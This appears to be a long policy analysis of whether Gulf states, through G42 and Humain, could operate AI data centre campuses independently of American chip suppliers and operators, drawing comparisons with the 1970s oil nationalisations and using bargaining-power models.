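If G42 lost access to new American chips in April 2027, it would still have its buildings, its power supply and the chips already installed. To run a campus alone, it would also need engineers who could keep thousands of chips working together, a source of new chips, good AI models, and customers.

The Gulf states are strongest at building and powering sites, which their own companies do with hired contractors. G42 also runs its own clusters, and anyone can download a capable model. But the realistic suppliers of advanced chips are nearly all American, and Gulf operators have not yet shown they could fill their planned campuses without American customers.

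### Building and powering sites

Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, had 24 data centers running and eight under construction in October 2024, according to The National (2024). Its chief executive said it had about 74 percent of the Emirati market and 360 megawatts of capacity. A year later, its technology chief told the state news agency that the company was running about 250 megawatts and building another 400, Zawya reported. The 360-megawatt figure probably included unfinished buildings.

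The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were a large step for Khazna, which finished the two buildings about nineteen months after the groundbreaking in May 2025. Khazna first expected to open its 100-megawatt center in Ajman in the third quarter of 2025 but later moved the opening of the first phase to December 2026, according to EnterpriseAM.

Saudi Arabia's data center capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 in early 2026, according to official figures cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, about four times that total. The kingdom does not need American builders to reach that target. In October 2026, an Egyptian and an Indian contractor jointly won a contract to build a Humain data center, according to *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (MEED, 2026).

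A developer that hires contractors can also manage with a small staff. DAMAC Digital, a Dubai company, has about 600 employees on three continents and aims to have more than 700 megawatts running by early 2027. Aramco, by comparison, had nearly 56,000 employees in 1984.

Electricity may be harder to provide than buildings. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) reports that Emirati data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 2 percent of national demand, and that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects them to use just over 6 by 2030. But Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the planned campus, would alone use almost 9 terawatt-hours a year at full power. Wood Mackenzie therefore seems to assume that it will be unfinished or partly idle in 2030. The full 5-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of the electricity the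 country used in 2025.

Chambers notes that the Emirates may need more gas turbines. The country could buy them from German or Japanese manufacturers as well as American ones, and a South Korean consortium built its nuclear plant. Air defense is a greater weakness. Much of the country's system is American-made, and although the Emirates intercepted thousands of Iranian missiles and drones in 2026, some attacks still damaged data centers. Reuters reports that the redesign of the campus includes interceptors and jamming equipment.

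### How much does cheap power save?

Saudi Arabia charges cloud data centers 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while American industry pays about 9 cents on average. Marks, in *The Landlord Question*, cites an estimate by KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research center, that the lower price reduces the lifetime cost of a data center by 30 percent. The Saudi building and chip costs reported earlier suggest a smaller saving for an AI campus. The table assumes that a building lasts twenty years, chips last five, and the site runs at full power.

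| Cost of one megawatt over five years | At the US electricity price | At the Saudi price |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Chips | $11.7 million | $11.7 million |
| Electricity | $3.9 million | $2.1 million |
| Total | $18.1 million | $16.3 million |

On these figures, cheap electricity saves about 10 percent. The saving would be smaller still if Humain's loan covered only part of the price of its chips. KAPSARC's estimate may include other savings or apply to data centers with cheaper equipment.

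The Saudi price may also be hard to maintain. In KAPSARC's high-growth scenario, AI data centers would use up to 11.6 percent of the kingdom's electricity by 2030. Marks points out that the state can easily subsidize an industry that uses 1 percent of the country's power, but at 11 percent the state might have to pass the cost on to households, other industries or the data centers.

### Running large clusters

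A cluster is a group of chips connected to work on the same job. Its operator has to install compatible software and find and replace failed parts. Training a large model is especially demanding because a single failure can interrupt a job running on thousands of chips.

The best evidence that a Gulf company can run an AI campus is a cluster near Buffalo, New York, operated by Core42, G42's cloud company. The cluster has more than 9,000 chips from the American company AMD, according to company text published by SpaceDaily. Core42's Maximus supercomputer ranked 20th in the world on the TOP500 list. Middle East AI News' *Core42 expands US AI compute with 42MW Buffalo expansion* reports that Core42 has since expanded the site from 18 to 60 megawatts and runs ten sites worldwide. The American company TeraWulf provides the Buffalo site, so an Emirati operator is working in an American-owned data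 center, the reverse of the usual Gulf arrangement.

A TOP500 ranking measures a cluster's speed on a standard calculation, which is weak evidence of how well it serves customers. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an independent review of cloud providers, is more useful. Core42 gave the testers access to clusters in Buffalo with two common systems for managing jobs, Slurm and Kubernetes. In an April 2026 update, the testers called getting their software to work there "a battle". The ready-made software packages for AMD chips were built for AMD's own network cards, but Core42 had installed cards from Broadcom. AMD was partly responsible, but solving such problems is a large part of an operator's job.

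The Abu Dhabi campus will be a much bigger test. If each chip there uses as much power as in Humain's latest Nvidia systems, the first 200 megawatts would power about 64,000 chips, seven times as many as Core42 reported in Buffalo. American companies expect to operate most of them, so G42 may get little experience running a site that large.

Core42 is less independent in ordinary cloud computing. It describes its cloud for governments and businesses as Microsoft's Azure with a Core42 control system on top, so it would have to replace most of that service if Microsoft withdrew. Core42's separate AI cloud works with chips from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. Humain has less of a record to judge, since it doesn't plan to install the first chips of its latest Nvidia expansion until the end of 2026.

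### Who would do the work?

It is unclear how many of the engineers at G42 and Humain are nationals, foreign residents or staff on loan from suppliers. Job totals do not show this either. Khazna's figure of more than 1,150 jobs for each new facility, which Dayanand reports in *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity across key markets*, includes construction workers.

A report from the Middle East Institute on building a shared Gulf AI industry lists technical talent among the things the region still needs. It recommends creating new AI labs and education programs and recruiting from Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq. The Emirates already has a specialized AI university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and Saudi Arabia has an AI program at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. But people who can design a model can't necessarily keep a cluster running.

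AI agents could reduce the number of engineers a host needs. They can now carry out long software tasks with little supervision, and much of an operator's work consists of such tasks, including tracing faults and adapting software to an unfamiliar network card. Technicians would still have to replace broken parts, and experienced engineers would have to decide which changes an agent could safely make to a system customers were using.

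The strongest AI agents run on American companies' models. A host state that replaced American engineers with these agents could lose the agents faster than it would have lost the engineers, because the supplier could close its account. Running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on the state's own chips would avoid this, but the agents would probably be less capable. It is unclear whether agents have yet reduced staffing at any Gulf site.

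### Obtaining chips

G42 has looked for alternatives to Nvidia, but the three that Semafor named in September 2025 (AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm) are all American. Buying from them could protect G42 against Nvidia's prices or a shortage of its chips, but not against a US refusal to supply it.

The main alternative outside the United States is China's Huawei. The Middle East Institute estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip was one generation, or two to three years, behind the best American designs. Huawei has since released newer chips. The institute considered volume the greater problem, because China could not yet make and deploy enough advanced chips abroad to equip a gigawatt site. Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. A Gulf state with cheap power could tolerate the extra electricity use more easily than the shortage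 of chips.

Huawei could supply a smaller national system. Malaysia has used Huawei's Ascend chips to run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Huawei opened an AI data center in Riyadh in 2023. But a Gulf state that bought Huawei chips for a campus would risk losing access to American ones, and both G42 and Humain have made commitments about Chinese technology.

G42 has cut its Chinese links the most, having removed its Huawei equipment. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in 2023 that it would phase out purchases from Huawei (Fortune, 2023). Marks reports that Humain has said it will not build on Chinese technology, but the rest of the Saudi economy has kept its Chinese links. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that Huawei still has a role in the 5G network of the Saudi telecoms company STC, and that Washington has not required a break as complete as G42's. Saudi Arabia could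 therefore return to Chinese suppliers more easily than Abu Dhabi.

The Next Web reports that China has been weighing export controls on its models and chips, so a Gulf state that switched to Chinese suppliers might need Chinese export licences in place of American ones.

Soliman told Hancock that both companies want to stay in the "American AI ecosystem", and that bringing in outside investors, possibly including an American majority owner, is a way to keep their access.

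### Finding a model

Models are easier to obtain than chips because some developers publish their weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed American ones.

The Gulf's own models do not compete with the leading American models, but they can still be useful. Emirati ministries use Falcon, a model developed in Abu Dhabi, according to Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?*. The Mohamed bin Zayed University developed another Emirati model, K2 Think, with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras, starting from Qwen, an open-weight model by China's Alibaba. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds no evident contractual barrier to building on Qwen, so G42's promises to the United States seem to have left room for Chinese models.

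Saudi Arabia also uses models from both sides. Humain plans to build Saudi language models on Amazon's cloud, and Al Majalla reports that DeepSeek's models run in the Dammam data centers of Aramco Digital, the oil company's technology arm. A host could also use an American open-weight model, such as the one from OpenAI that Core42 already offers its customers. The French company Mistral, in which Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested, is another possible supplier.

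In July 2026 G42 joined an alliance on open and secure AI that Nvidia had started. Peng Xiao said then that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). A campus that had lost its American partners would need frontier open models, because the companies that own the best closed models could refuse to supply it.

Downloading a model does not guarantee access to the next version, because its developer could stop publishing weights. A government that had built services around one model would then have to adapt them to another or keep using the old one. The old model could still be acceptable for translating documents or answering routine questions from citizens. The lack of new versions would matter more to a company that wanted the most capable model and could rent it elsewhere.

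### Finding customers

Humain's first large customers are mostly foreign. An American company is to take most of its latest Nvidia expansion. The Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius may take up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon under a preliminary agreement with Humain, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. So not every customer has to be American, but Nebius rents computing to others and would need to find users for this capacity.

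*Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Saudi developer DataVolt also intends to export computing from a $1 billion data center in NEOM, the development zone that includes Oxagon. Marks doubts that there will be enough demand. The leading American AI companies have committed most of their training through 2027 to other suppliers. Businesses that run finished models could use Gulf data centers, but they care about price and delay and can also choose sites in Virginia, Dublin or Singapore. Regional customers are more dependable, but Marks thinks they may not fill the 1.9 gigawatts that Humain plans for 2030.

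A Gulf operator might have an advantage with governments in the region. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand records from American cloud companies even if the servers are abroad. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that a ministry or national oil company could reveal its plans through the questions it asks a model. Such customers might accept a slightly weaker model from a local operator to keep records of those questions from US authorities.

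Humain is also using investment to find customers. Hancock reports that Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will back only companies that agree either to use Saudi data centers for part of their computing or to employ staff in the kingdom. Saudi Arabia used a similar method in 1989, when it bought a stake in Texaco's American refineries and secured a long-term buyer for its crude.

Chinese AI companies are another possible source of demand, because they are short of advanced chips. Marks notes that Humain's promise not to build on Chinese technology does not stop it from renting American chips to Chinese customers. If Humain did so, Washington might make it choose between keeping those customers and getting more chips.

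### What the oil states could do, hire or buy

When the Gulf states took over their oil, they also lacked some of the abilities they needed. The table compares their position in the mid-1970s with that of the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2026.

| Ability | Oil in the mid-1970s | AI campuses in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building sites | Hired from foreign companies | Local developers with hired contractors |
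| Daily operation | Mostly local workers under foreign managers | Core42 runs clusters; American firms are to run the largest sites |
| Replacing equipment | Available from suppliers in several countries | Advanced chips mostly American and subject to US permission |
| Having something to sell | Crude oil, whoever produced it | Computing time; open-weight models, but not the best closed ones |
| Finding customers | Former owners bought most of the oil | Foreign technology firms, with some regional demand |

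The AI hosts are further ahead in construction than the oil states were, but probably further behind in operation, since Saudis were already doing most of Aramco's daily work before the state owned any of it. Money can fill skill gaps in both industries. Saudi Arabia paid Aramco's former owners for engineers, and a campus owner could recruit cluster engineers from many countries, though it might not find enough of them.

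Chips are the exception, because the American government can withhold them even when the manufacturer wants to sell. Iran faced a boycott of its oil in 1951, but by the 1970s the Gulf states had enough willing buyers to avoid one. A state hosting an AI campus would similarly have to wait until enough suppliers were willing to sell it chips.

### The Emirati ambition and the sceptical view

In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer makes a hopeful case for the UAE's plan to produce computing power and rent it to the whole region, noting that the country moved from pearls to oil within a few generations. But even this article calls the plan the bet "most likely to fail".

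The Middle East Institute is more confident. It argues that the Gulf has the energy and money that other regions lack, and could install 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. But this estimate depends on American chips and partners, so it is better support for the Gulf becoming a major computing center than for the Gulf running one alone.

Marks describes Saudi Arabia as a landlord that supplies the building and electricity while the tenants bring the chips, models and customers. This fits the Emirati deals with Microsoft and OpenAI better than Humain's agreement with Nvidia, under which Humain will own the chips. Marks thinks a landlord could gain considerable power, because tenants would find it hard to move their data and customers. But in the same article he calls running finished models "migratory", and a company that keeps copies of its model in several countries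 could leave quite easily.

Rivalry also weakens the hosts. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* observes that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building competing campuses and buying chips separately, although they have coordinated on oil through OPEC. If one rejected American conditions, American firms could send their chips and customers to the other.

Whether a Gulf state could run an AI campus without American companies may depend on how it spends the rent. Marks contrasts Singapore, which spent thirty years building a semiconductor industry through its universities and local design firms, with Ireland, which has hosted American data centers for decades but developed little of the technology itself. Saudi Arabia has the money to follow Singapore's example, but so far it has put much more into infrastructure than into research.

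## Does bargaining power move to the host as a campus ages?

The oil companies' bargaining power fell from its highest point before they drilled to its lowest once the wells were running. Some analysts expect American firms to lose bargaining power in the same way after they fill the Gulf's data centers with chips. Others think the host will stay dependent on American suppliers because chips, unlike oilfields, need replacing every few years.

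### The case that it does

Shortly before President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that Washington could still "drive a hard bargain", because China could not make enough advanced chips even for itself. But if American companies moved the infrastructure behind their best AI systems to the Gulf, they warned, the United States could become as dependent on the region as it had been on Middle Eastern oil. This is an obsolescing bargain, though they do not use Vernon's term.

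*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk money into its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. The host can tax the site, require a local partner and make the company keep certain data in the country. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported in late 2024 that a host also gains influence over copyright, safety rules and who may use the chips.

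The host's legal authority could outweigh the companies' agreements. Chavez argues that an American export licence can limit how a site uses its chips but gives Washington little continuing control over daily operations or knowledge of them. Without clearer legal arrangements, the host's sovereignty over the buildings "may ultimately override" American influence. Washington could still revoke a licence, but Chavez expects it to do so only after the damage is done, and expects the move to be very expensive and politically damaging.

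Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that local law may let a government compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, host governments could use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the cost of relocating would make it hard to undo.

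These powers apply only within the host's borders. A Gulf state could order an American operator to give up a building or take a local partner, but it could not order the supplier in California to send the next generation of chips. Similarly, the Carnegie researchers point out that AI software needs frequent updates, so a version running on a local site falls behind once its provider withdraws. In this respect a campus differs from a Saudi oil well, which produced the same crude whoever owned it.

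### How much of a campus is left after four years?

In their financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips and other computing equipment last four years, and that buildings, power and cooling systems last fifteen. They cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data center's capital cost, and an estimate of about 70 percent from the research group Epoch AI.

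The building and grid connection for the Saudi projects described earlier cost about $10.4 million per megawatt. If that is 20 to 30 percent of the total, the equipment costs between $24 million and $42 million per megawatt, or two to four times what Humain borrowed for chips. The loan therefore probably covered only part of that cost, so the building makes up less of a campus's value than the loan suggested.

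The table uses the lower equipment cost and assumes that nobody buys new chips.

| Years after opening | Book value of equipment per megawatt | Book value of building and grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $24.3 million | $10.4 million |
| 2 | $12.1 million | $9.0 million |
| 4 | None | $7.6 million |
| 8 | None | $4.9 million |

In Vernon's theory, the host has leverage over a foreign company because the company can't move its assets. At a campus where an American operator owns the chips and a Gulf company owns the building, the operator has fully depreciated the chips after four years, while the Gulf company still has nearly three-quarters of the building's cost to recover. The host then has more sunk money than the foreign firm. Where the Gulf company also pays for the chips, as G42 reportedly does at Stargate UAE, nearly all the sunk money is the host's from the start.

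Old chips can earn money after their book value reaches zero, and companies replace them every three to six years. An operator that replaces a quarter of its equipment every year still has about half of the original cost at risk, or roughly $12 billion for a one-gigawatt campus, but it can reduce that sum by ordering less. Oil companies had to postpone investment deliberately so that the government would lose something by breaking the agreement. A data center operator has this protection without planning for it, because its chips need replacing every few years.

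A company operating an oilfield has no such exit. Abu Dhabi's main onshore concession ran for seventy-five years, and the state then sold new forty-year rights to the same fields. Over the combined 115 years, a data center would need about twenty-nine generations of chips. Oil left in the ground could also rise in value, as it did in late 1973.

### Would a takeover pay without new chips?

The inequality used earlier for oil says that a host gains from a takeover when qV − P > sV. V is the value of the output, q is the fraction the host could achieve alone, s is its present share and P is the cost of taking over. For a campus the comparison has to cover several years, because without new chips the output loses value. If it loses a fraction d each year, then n years of output are worth A times the first year's, where:

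A = 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹

The host gains when qAV − P > snV. The right-hand side uses the full n years because an American operator that stayed would presumably keep replacing its chips.

Suppose chips lose 30% of their earning power each year (d = 0.3). After four years, they have lost about three-quarters of it, which fits their accounting life. Ten years of output are then worth only 3.24 times the first year's.

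The Carnegie model also helps to estimate s. Its new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $24 million a year per megawatt. Suppose the host's company makes 15 percent a year on the building and grid connection, and the state sells electricity at the Saudi price and taxes profits at the Emirati rate of 9 percent. The company and the state would together receive $3.0 million to $3.4 million a year per megawatt, or 13 to 14 percent of the operator's revenue.

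The calculation below rounds this to 0.15 and sets V at 100. It assumes a skilled host (q = 0.9) and a P of 50, about the net book value of chips halfway through their life. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Host's ten-year income after a takeover | Host's ten-year income now | Does a takeover pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 150 | Yes |
| Output keeps its value, like an oilfield's | 850 | 150 | Yes |
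| Host can buy new chips for 30 a year | 550 | 150 | Yes |
| Half of the customers leave | 96 | 150 | No |
| Output loses half its value each year | 130 | 150 | No |
| Host's present share is 0.3 | 242 | 300 | No |
| Washington also stops new chips for a second, equal campus | 140 | 150 | No |

Ageing cuts the host's gain from 700 to 92, but the host still gains because it receives so little of the revenue as a landlord. The short life of chips therefore protects an American operator less than it first appears to.

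But the gain is small enough that several likely events could cancel it. Foreign companies have signed up for much of the Gulf's planned capacity, and some would leave after a hostile takeover. The Emirates also depend on American chips at many sites, so if they seized one campus, they could lose access to new chips at all their sites. An operator could also make a takeover less tempting by paying a higher rent.

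Access to new chips makes the largest difference that either government can control. The host's gain rises from 92 to 400 if it has that access, after subtracting what it pays for the chips. These figures are rough, and the Carnegie researchers call their conclusions tentative. If the price of computing fell sharply, seized chips would earn much less than the model assumes.

### The cost of leaving

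A host can press an operator for better terms without taking anything over. The terms it can get depend on what the operator would lose by leaving, which changes as the chips age.

An operator that has just filled 100 megawatts with new chips would lose nearly $200 million for every month it took to find another hall with enough power. If the chips' value fell by 30 percent a year, they would earn about $69 million a month after three years, so leaving would cost much less. When the chips are due for replacement, the operator can compare sites almost as freely as before it arrived, and the host may be left with an empty hall.

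If this inference from the model's figures is right, the host's bargaining power would jump when new chips arrived and then fall until the next order, rather than grow steadily. An operator could reduce these swings by replacing its chips in small batches, and a host could protect itself with a lease that outlasts several generations of chips.

The model also implies a rough limit on what the Emirates could demand before construction. A site there is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, or about $350 million on a 100-megawatt project worth $10 billion. If the Emirates asked for more than that, the company would do better to build in the United States. After installation, two months without power would cost the company more than that $350 million.

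### Could the company build somewhere else?

The Emirates' advantage comes mainly from speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared ten countries and estimated that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A year's delay costs an American site $543 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, which few other governments can do.

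In 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought worries about an American power shortage were overblown, because regulators could speed up permits and companies could find energy in Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway. The later model partly supports them, since it ranks the United States second, with Finland, Canada and India close behind. But with an extra year's delay, the United States drops to fifth.

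Such delays have become more likely. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute in September 2026, cites a survey in which opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent of Americans in four months. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay around a fifth of planned projects. Each blocked project in the United States makes an existing data hall in Abu Dhabi harder to replace.

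Soliman expects energy to become a tighter constraint on AI than chips, which would favor the Gulf. But the region's electricity supply is also limited. The Gulf monarchies together generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States. The 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar are planning would need about a tenth of the Gulf's 2023 total if it ran all year.

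### How much computing could the Gulf withhold?

The Carnegie researchers suggest that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like OPEC's power over energy. They argue that even a single-digit share would be enough to "inflict real costs" if the host could credibly take it offline.

| Measure | Gulf share |
|---|---|
| World oil output, 1973 | About a fifth |
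| Oil traded between countries, 1973 | About a third |
| World's advanced AI computing, 2025 | At most 11% |
| AI capacity the world may add in about five years | 3% to 5% |

The oil figures are approximate and cover Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Qatar. The 11 percent is the remainder after the American share of about 75 percent and the Chinese share of 14 percent, so it includes Europe, Japan and everyone else. The last row compares the Gulf's plans with Soliman's forecast that the world will try to add 200 to 300 gigawatts. Using Epoch AI's lower forecast of just over 100 gigawatts in use by 2030 would raise the Gulf's share to almost 10 percent.

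Even a small share of supply can matter. The Arab production cuts of late 1973 removed only about 7 percent of the world's oil, but there was almost no spare capacity elsewhere, and buyers bid the price up. Computing may be in a similar position while AI companies are short of chips. Unlike oil, computing can't be stockpiled, so customers would have no reserve to draw on if a host cut supply.

Soliman gives another reason to share CSIS's doubts about a computing embargo. Operators can copy systems and move work to other sites, so losing a few data centers would not cause an oil-style shock. This holds only if the other sites have spare capacity. Work that can wait, such as training a model, would be easier to move than a service that a regional bank or ministry uses constantly.

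The Arab producers also earned more in 1974 from selling less oil, because the higher price applied to everything they still sold. A Gulf state that cut off American customers would lose the rent they pay, and the higher price of computing would mainly benefit data centers in the United States.

CSIS describes the relationship as "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology. Based on the figures above, the Gulf is more dependent for now, because its largest campuses need American chips, while the United States has most of the world's AI computing even without the Gulf.

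### Would the Gulf states bargain together?

In 1972 Yamani negotiated for five states at once. It is hard to imagine anyone doing the same for the Gulf's data centers, since the states no longer coordinate fully even on oil. The Emirates left OPEC on 1 May 2026 after nearly sixty years, according to Michigan Public's *The United Arab Emirates is quitting OPEC oil cartel* (2026). Qatar had left in 2019, so only two of the four states that took over their concessions in the 1970s, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, are still members.

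The Emirates had spent $150 billion raising their oil production capacity to about 5 million barrels a day, but their quota was only 3.5 million (Enerdata, *UAE announces exit OPEC effective 1 May 2026 after 59 years*, 2026). Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had disagreed over that limit. The Emirati energy minister said his country had decided alone to leave OPEC, without Saudi involvement (bne IntelliNews, *UAE announces its withdrawal from OPEC*, 2026).

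A joint position on computing would face a harder version of the same problem. Each state would have to leave expensive halls empty to raise the rent for all of them, while chips already installed kept losing value. American licensing divides the states further. Many Emirati buyers no longer need a licence, but Saudi buyers still do, so Saudi Arabia has reason to offer Washington concessions in return for the same treatment.

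Rivalry among host states weakens them most while they are trying to win a new project. Once the campuses are running, rivalry could help them, because each state could demand any better terms that another had won. The oil producers did this without bargaining together.

### Protection and the 2026 war

On 26 February 2026, Soliman argued that because computing work can be moved between sites, the United States would benefit from Gulf data centers without having to defend them as it had defended oil. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites three days later. As he had predicted, the strikes caused no worldwide shortage of computing, but Amazon's regional services were still disrupted in September. Moving the work was evidently harder than his argument implied, at least for customers who needed it done nearby.

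The war weakened the Emirates' position with investors. The price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, according to an estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. They also tested two scenarios for a new site in the Emirates:

| Scenario | Delay | Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | Value compared with a US site |
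|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

Even a short war would eliminate the Emirates' advantage, so the state would have to offer better terms or pay for the protection itself. Its need for American interceptors gives Washington more leverage. CSIS also identifies the undersea cables that carry the region's data as a weakness. In 2024, damage to four of them in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

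Other evidence from the war points the opposite way. State-backed companies kept building the Abu Dhabi campus, with measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, and Saudi Arabia's Humain was still planning more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper. American partners have not publicly abandoned the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that a concentration of valuable AI sites abroad could draw the United States into new commitments to defend them. If so, hosting American data centers might strengthen a country's claim to protection.

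Dependence on American forces did not stop the oil takeovers. Saudi Arabia relied on the United States for weapons throughout the 1970s, and Kuwait needed an American-led coalition to free it in 1991, sixteen years after it had taken full control of its oil. The US government cared more about keeping these governments friendly than about who owned the shares.

### Why Washington accepted the oil takeovers

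American officials judged the 1972 agreement mainly by its effect on oil supply. Irwin told President Nixon that the companies would keep selling most of the oil until the early 1980s, "thereby assuring some stability of supply". He expected consuming countries to dislike the slightly higher prices but accept the deal. He reported the future 51 percent state share without objecting to it.

Cold War politics gave Washington a reason to prefer Yamani's terms, although the memorandum does not mention the Soviet Union. Iraq had signed a friendship treaty with Moscow in April 1972, two months before seizing the Iraq Petroleum Company's northern fields. Irwin counted Libya and Iraq among OPEC's "more radical states". If the companies had defeated Yamani, they would have embarrassed the leading opponent of outright nationalization.

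The US government had already paid once to keep Saudi Arabia friendly. Aramco could credit Saudi Arabia's 1950 income tax against its US taxes, which cut its US tax bill from about $50 million to about $6 million in a year. Saudi Arabia received the money without Congress having to vote for foreign aid. George McGhee, who had been responsible for the Middle East at the State Department in 1950, defended the policy before a Senate subcommittee in 1974. He said the main danger at the time of the policy had been that nationalist leaders would overthrow weak governments friendly to the West.

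The tax credit also made the companies less inclined to resist higher Saudi taxes. It did not cover what they paid to buy back the state's oil, so it explains Washington's general attitude better than it explains Washington's acceptance of participation.

Saudi goodwill became more valuable to the United States after the embargo. The United States wanted the kingdom to produce plenty of oil and invest its earnings in America, and fighting over Aramco's shares would have endangered both. In June 1974, the month Saudi Arabia announced it would take 60 percent of Aramco, the two governments set up a joint commission on economic cooperation.

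Washington also had no good way to refuse. It could send messages to Riyadh and let the companies negotiate as a group. But it did not license the drills and pumps that kept Saudi oil flowing, and European and Japanese firms would gladly have bought the oil.

### Chip licensing since 2023

The United States can withhold AI chips, a power it lacked with oil, but it has often changed its policy on how to use that power.

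| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Biden administration restricts advanced chip exports to the Gulf |
| September 2024 | It approves chips for a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates |
| January 2025 | It announces a worldwide system of limits, the "diffusion rule" |
| May 2025 | Trump administration abandons that system |
| November 2025 | It approves chips for G42 and Humain |
| July 2026 | It exempts many Emirati buyers from licences, but no Saudi ones |
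| April 2027 | G42's exemption expires unless the US extends it or G42 becomes an American company |

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 35,000 chips each to G42 and Humain (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). It said it would monitor compliance with its security and reporting requirements but did not spell them out in its announcement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publishing those requirements and setting out a clear plan for future exports to the Gulf.

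Secret conditions and frequent changes give Washington room to bargain, but they also make its promises less valuable. A Gulf company planning a building to last fifteen years cannot know whether it can still buy chips in the fifth, so it has good reason to look for other suppliers or to demand American tenants who bring their own chips.

In November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes this as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty over American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. If a tax drove American operators out while G42 and Humain could still import chips, Washington would unintentionally transfer part of the business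 to local companies.

### Would Washington accept a gradual transfer again?

A gradual transfer could meet the tests that Irwin applied in 1972. American firms would keep access to the computing by renting it, as the oil companies kept access to crude, and they would be compensated for their chips. The host government would remain friendly, whereas it might otherwise turn to China, even though China is short of chips.

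Washington has accepted some local ownership by approving chips for Humain and G42. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends continuing such partnerships, with safeguards to keep the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing. Three-quarters of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, so that limit would leave room for a large transfer.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would set limits much earlier. They would let American firms build some data centers with companies like G42 but would keep the firms' largest operations out of the region. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

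The main new obstacle is what a local operator could do with the equipment. Washington had little reason to fear that a rival would learn from exported Saudi oil how to produce more. But a local operator could rent a campus's chips to Chinese companies or expose the weights of an American model to theft. Chavez argues that these risks become harder to detect the further American firms are from the systems that train and run the models. Washington would therefore probably be more willing to let a Gulf company own the chips than to see the American operator removed.

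Washington's power to refuse chip licenses is also less secure than it looks from the rules alone. Cutting off a Gulf state would reduce Nvidia's sales and could leave American tenants in data centers whose owner no longer wanted to cooperate. The potential damage will grow with each gigawatt American companies occupy in the region. At the end of 2026 they occupy very little of the planned capacity, so Washington can still set conditions for G42's next approval in April 2027 without risking much of the American computing supply.
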